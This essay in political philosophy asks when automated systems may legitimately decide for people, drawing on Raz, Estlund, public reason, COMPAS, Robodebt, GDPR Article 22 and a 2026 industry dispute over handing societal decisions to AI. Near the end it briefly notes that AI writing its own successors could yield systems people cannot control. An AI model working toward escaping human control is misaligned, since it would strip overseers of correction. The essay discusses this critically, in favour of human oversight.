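A driver already has a very strong reason not to hit a child who runs into the road. If automatic braking would avoid the child more often than she would, she does better to leave it on, and hardly anyone thinks choosing the moment to brake matters more than the child's life. A law that requires her to leave it on can therefore bind her. The brakes have no authority over her, because they slow the car without telling her to do anything. Raz compares following an authority to using a technical device, since in both cases a person uses her own judgment to decide what to rely on.

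The law might not bind everyone. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz accepted that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. A driver who was safer than the machine could make the same claim. Most drivers might be able to make it if the machine were only slightly safer than the average driver, but few could if the machine had a record like Waymo's. Even excellent drivers have some reason to accept a general rule, because the police can't quickly tell them from people who only think they are excellent.

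Raz adds that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects". A mandate based on crash data that only the manufacturer could see would fail this test. Kirby finds that Raz's writings conflict on whether people must also believe that the authority is legitimate. Requiring belief would let a driver escape the braking law by refusing to believe the statistics. For a traffic rule, it is more sensible to require only that people be able to find out whether the authority is legitimate, which means the state has to publish its evidence and let outsiders check it.

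Treatment is different because a patient's decision can change what she has reason to do. Raz describes people who live autonomously as "part creators of their own moral world", meaning that their commitments partly determine what is valuable for them. A woman who must choose between chemotherapy and the chance to have children may not yet have a settled preference that a program could predict, so the second condition protects her choice. That condition doesn't protect a nurse who wants to exceed the maximum safe dose, because nothing of value depends on her working out the limit herself.

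The first condition can also mislead when applied to voting. Suppose an election has a right answer, and each of 1,001 voters independently has a 55 percent chance of finding it. The majority will be right about 99.9 percent of the time, because individual mistakes mostly cancel out. Suppose a program is right 90 percent of the time. Each voter would greatly improve her own odds by obeying it, but if they all did, the majority would be wrong in one election out of ten instead of fewer than one in a thousand. Real voters' mistakes are not independent, so the true loss would be smaller. Many elections also have no right answer, because they are partly about what people want, and then it's unclear what the program would be better at.

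Critics say Raz's conditions would grant legitimacy to rulers whom nobody chose. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's first condition doesn't capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. According to *The Limits of Razian Authority*, his complaint is that the condition doesn't rule out rational and expert dictators. Raz could reply that citizens have reason to decide public matters for themselves. But one vote in a city of a million gives a person almost no control over her life, so personal autonomy can't explain much of the value of voting. A better explanation is that voting gives each person as much say as anyone else, which she would lose under a dictator even if her life went well.

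### "What makes you boss?"

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what to do. He denies that this gives them authority: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from knowing better to having authority the expert/boss fallacy.

In a 2006 debate on the essay site Cato Unbound, Estlund argued that even if economists do know best, some reasonable citizens could doubt it, and the state cannot expect them to accept the economists' knowledge as a justification for ruling them. He therefore requires a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view.

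The economist Bryan Caplan replied to Estlund in *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's defense of democracy was close to circular. The suspicion is fair if "reasonable" just means "willing to accept democracy", but the word can mean more than that when people dispute a safety record. A person can reasonably accept the crash counts but doubt the human benchmark, since competent researchers have produced quite different benchmarks for San Francisco. Denying the crash counts without giving any grounds is unreasonable. But even people who accept every figure can reasonably disagree about how much safety is worth how much freedom.

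The philosopher Jason Brennan wants to keep uninformed and irrational people from voting, and *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a post by Caplan, praises his answer to Estlund. Brennan argues that incompetence disqualifies people from holding power over others, not that knowledge entitles anyone to rule. He compares this to a defendant's right to object to a jury that ignored the evidence. This is a serious argument against human officials who make many more errors than a program would. However, disqualifying an official doesn't give the program a right to decide, just as removing a drunk judge wouldn't entitle the best-informed spectator to take her place.

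*Authority and Expertise* defends a narrower role for experts, whose authority can be justified when it makes up for other people's unreliability. This remedy fails if people run into much the same problems when they try to follow the expert. Automatic brakes can help a sleepy driver who makes no judgment at all, but a voter who can't tell good economic policies from bad ones will also struggle to tell which company's policy program to obey.

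### Rules that reasonable citizens could accept

Estlund's demand belongs to a wider tradition called public reason. Its central idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, is that the rules of common life must be justifiable to everyone they claim to bind. *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* (Brändle and Schmidt, 2021) applies the American philosopher John Rawls's version to self-driving cars. Rawls thought free societies will always contain reasonable people with incompatible religions and philosophies, so the state may not base important rules on only one of these belief systems.

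Brändle and Schmidt start with commitments that all reasonable citizens share, such as a right to mobility and the belief that nobody may impose a serious health risk on others. These conflict whenever anyone drives. Citizens then try adjusting the commitments in different ways and adopt the most plausible combination, which they can revise later. Brändle and Schmidt don't think an opinion poll can replace this process. They argue that a rule based only on a balance of power tends to disappear when the balance changes, whereas people have their own reasons to keep a rule that fits their convictions.

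If citizens share few commitments, a state could hold self-driving cars to roughly the same rules as human drivers. Brändle and Schmidt call this a stopgap and find it unsatisfying, because machines could follow better rules than people can. They also think deep enough disagreement could justify keeping the cars off the road. They imagine a follower of Kant who cannot in good conscience use cars programmed on utilitarian principles. As such cars took over, she would be shut out of the transport system.

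Their example is about permitting the cars, but it counts even more against a ban on human driving. She can drive herself while human driving is legal, but under a ban she must act against her conscience or stay at home. A ban therefore needs wider agreement about how the cars behave than a permit does. The state could look for crash rules that people accept for different reasons. One rule that Brändle and Schmidt mention would have a car keep to its path in an unavoidable crash unless turning would greatly reduce the risk to whoever is worst off.

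They also worry that nobody can check whether software trained on examples follows the values a society has agreed on. Regulators can partly address this by testing what a car does in thousands of staged situations, but they may not learn why it acts as it does.

Public justification doesn't automatically favor human drivers. A cyclist can also ask why she should accept extra danger so that other people may drive. Requiring every driver's agreement to change the law would give drivers a veto that cyclists lack. Allowing human driving needs a justification as much as ending it does, and custom is a poor justification to offer someone hit by a driver.

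### How a legislature can require a machine without obeying it

Drivers must stop at a red light, but the light has no authority of its own. An elected council decided to install it and can remove it, and the law defines what it means. A legislature could require machine driving in the same way, with the machine's accuracy as one of its reasons. The table shows how the legislature could divide the decisions.

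| Decision | Who makes it | How a resident can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people may drive in the city center | Elected council or legislature | Voting, campaigning or a lawsuit over her rights |
| How safe the cars must be, and for which road users | The same body, after public hearings | The same ways |
| Whether a software version meets the standard | Public regulator | Checking the published data and asking a court to review the approval |
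| When to brake or change lanes | The car's software | A complaint to the regulator or a claim against the company |

Under this arrangement, the commuter who uses the machine is obeying the legislature. If the law instead required cars to meet whatever safety standard the company chose, the company would be making public policy. If lawsuits and insurance costs forced people to stop driving, that de facto ban would be worse in one respect, because there would be no vote to reverse.

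Estlund's question also applies to a skilled driver who thinks the legislature got the facts wrong. She may be right about her own driving, but that doesn't entitle her to decide which risks everyone else must accept. She can argue, vote and sue, and she has a stronger claim to disobey if the law violates a basic right or the legislature shut people like her out of the decision, because winning a vote doesn't make every rule legitimate.

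### When the machine decides about a person

A program that sentences a defendant, stops a family's benefits or refuses asylum uses the state's power against a particular person. Unlike braking a car for a cyclist, these decisions involve judging what someone deserves. It is less clear that accuracy is enough to justify automating them, partly because people disagree about what a correct decision is.

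Some US courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica examined one such program, COMPAS, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, the program had rated 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 24 percent of white defendants. The program's developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups.

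Both claims can be true. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group will be rearrested, and 20 of 100 in another. A program flags 45 people in the first group, of whom 30 are rearrested, and 18 in the second, of whom 12 are. A flag is right two-thirds of the time in both groups, and the program flags 60 percent of the people in each group who will be rearrested. But it wrongly flags 15 of the 50 people in the first group who are not rearrested (30 percent) and only 6 of the 80 in the second (7.5 percent). Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that conflicts of this kind are unavoidable unless the groups have equal rearrest rates or the predictions are perfect. A legislature can't decide which kind of fairness to choose by collecting more data, and even a perfect prediction of rearrest wouldn't determine how much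 punishment a person deserves for what she has already done.

Asylum decisions are different because it is hard to check whether they were right. An applicant qualifies if she has a well-founded fear of persecution. If the state lets her stay, nobody finds out what would have happened at home, and if it sends her back, officials rarely follow up. Past decisions are a poor guide for a program to learn from. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombian applicants in Miami's immigration court had a 5 percent chance of success with one judge and an 88 percent chance with another. A program that treated like cases alike would remove this unfairness, but it would still have to apply somebody's view of how much fear is enough to qualify.

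In decisions about benefits, the law often sets a right answer, such as whether a family's income is below a limit. Accuracy matters most here, but someone has to be able to check it. From 2015, an Australian system known as Robodebt spread people's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported. If a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the system would treat her as earning $1,000 every fortnight and calculate that she had been overpaid while she was out of work. It raised debts against more than 400,000 people, who had to prove that they didn't owe the money. In 2019, the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

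A right to reasons and a hearing would have exposed this fault sooner. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare payments, and that the decision maker must give reasons. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court weighed the value of a hearing largely by how many errors it would prevent. If preventing errors were a hearing's only value, a sufficiently accurate program could make hearings unnecessary.

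Suppose a program is right in 999 asylum cases out of 1,000 but cannot explain any of its decisions. A woman it refuses cannot find out whether she is the exception, and neither can her lawyer. Legislators cannot tell whether it is applying the law they passed. Even if the refusal is correct, the state is sending her away without telling her why or listening to her. Reasonable people disagree about how many extra errors are worth accepting to avoid that, though most would accept some for a deportation and few or none for a parking permit.

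### Is there a right to a human decision?

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher extends Estlund's argument from experts to programs. "Algocracy" means rule by algorithm. A committee of economists can explain itself and answer questions, but if public bodies rely on programs whose reasoning people cannot follow, citizens lose the chance to understand decisions and take part in making them. Danaher considers resisting such programs, which would mean giving up their benefits, and accommodating them, for example by improving people's ability to understand them. He doubts that either will work without sacrificing other things people value in public decision making.

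Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that this kind of worry supports a general right to a human decision. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) considers several possible objections to the state's use of machine decisions: that they are inaccurate, badly reasoned or insensitive to individuals, that they leave people no part in the process, and that they have bad effects on society. Huq concludes that none of them justifies such a right, and that there are better ways to address the real problems. The evidence tentatively favors what he calls a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision".

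Huq's argument is strong against a rule that a person must make every first decision. If clerks make 12 errors in 100 benefits claims and a program makes 5, as in the earlier example, clerks deciding 100,000 claims would make 7,000 more errors than the program, and many of those errors would hurt poor families. His argument is weaker against a right to appeal to a person with the authority to change the result. That right need not slow down claims that nobody disputes, and the appeals would help the office find faults in the program.

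European law takes a middle course. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (2016) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- European or national law authorizes it and protects the person's rights and interests.
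- The person has explicitly consented.

Under Article 22's contract and consent exceptions, the person affected can still demand that a human intervene, give her own view and contest the decision. When a law authorizes the decision, the article leaves suitable safeguards to that law. A legislature can therefore allow fully automated benefits decisions, so the right is weakest where people have the least choice about whom they deal with. Article 22 also sets stricter conditions for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or religion.

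The word "solely" could make the right easy to avoid, because an agency could have a clerk approve every result. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score is an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed widening the contract exception so that a company could use it even where a person could have made the decision. Article 22 gives the affected person a right she can use herself, whereas the AI Act's rule on human oversight mainly concerns how suppliers design a system.

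An appeal can go to a human official because she can explain the decision to a court or a parliament and lose her job over it, even if she reasons no better than an AI. For a calculation of income, it may be enough that a minister answers for the program and that someone corrects its mistakes quickly. A prison sentence also expresses what the community thinks the defendant did and deserves, so the case is stronger for a judge who answers for the decision herself.

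### The dispute of November 2026

Some people now extend the argument from safer cars to decisions that affect a whole society. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, November 25, 2026), Madison Mills cites sources who describe a common view inside the AI company Anthropic that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Supporters argue that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive far less, if at all, once the cars are demonstrably safer.

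Executives at other companies objected without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." At a *New York Times* conference that month, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

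In a lecture, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticized what Ball calls a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes Ball as saying it is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. Ball published the lecture on November 18 as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were the author's own.

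Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Axios the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for greater efficiency or security. Castro reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which would be wrong even if it were more efficient, a position close to Estlund's.

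Amodei distinguished governing society from completing a task. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that he wrote that handing governance to AI is "a terrible idea". He has a mixed view of letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. Mills quotes him in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) as saying that more autonomy in such tasks is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives". He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans.

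Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. In February, he had said of AI that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Mills also reports his view that people will often want to "stay in charge" even where they make worse decisions than AI would. The two remarks are consistent and resemble Raz's first and second conditions. A passage in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to reconcile with them. It describes an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He offered this only as one possibility and said the judgments might derive from human values, but deciding how to distribute resources is a large part of governing.

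In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) objects that AI companies are already building machines to replace people, and that "No one voted for this". A company doesn't normally need a vote to develop a product. But the more its leaders expect the product to transform society, the weaker that defense becomes, and the stronger the case for legislators to set terms in advance.

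Self-driving cars are a poor precedent for handing over public decisions in general. Nearly everyone agrees that a crash is bad, researchers can count crashes, and a legislature can withdraw the cars' permits. But citizens disagree about how a country's income should be shared out, no benchmark can settle the matter, and whoever controlled people's incomes would be hard to remove.

### Where a task becomes government

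Amodei's distinction works well for a single car trip or a single drug, but less well for an asylum claim. A program could complete the whole task of reading the file, checking the evidence and writing the decision, but the result determines whether a person may live in the country.

A task can also turn into policy when one program does it everywhere. Suppose that a city's only cars belong to one fleet, and that driving more slowly near homes would add 30 seconds to each of a million daily trips. The delay would total about 3 million hours a year, or roughly $46 million at $15 an hour. If the software were programmed to minimize total cost and count each death as $10 million, it would choose the slower speed if that saved five lives a year, but not if it saved four. Choosing a speed for the whole fleet determines how the city trades time against lives, whereas a single driver who slows down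 is making a personal choice. The city council should make the fleet-wide choice in public, even if the software then carries it out.

Software development is another hard case, because AI can write the software for its own successors. Each step may be an ordinary programming task, but together the steps could produce systems that people cannot control. Amodei recognizes this and says such work may need limits and meaningful human supervision. So his test for autonomy has to consider what a task leads to, as well as whether it looks like governing.

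People could also lose control without formally handing over power. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that "We won't understand finance, we won't understand politics". A parliament might vote on a budget that programs had drafted, costed and checked, although no member or adviser could follow the reasoning. It would still have the legal right to decide, much as a radiologist who clicks "agree" on two hundred readings still has the right to disagree. To use that right, it would need people who could explain the budget's main choices and write a different budget if members voted it down.
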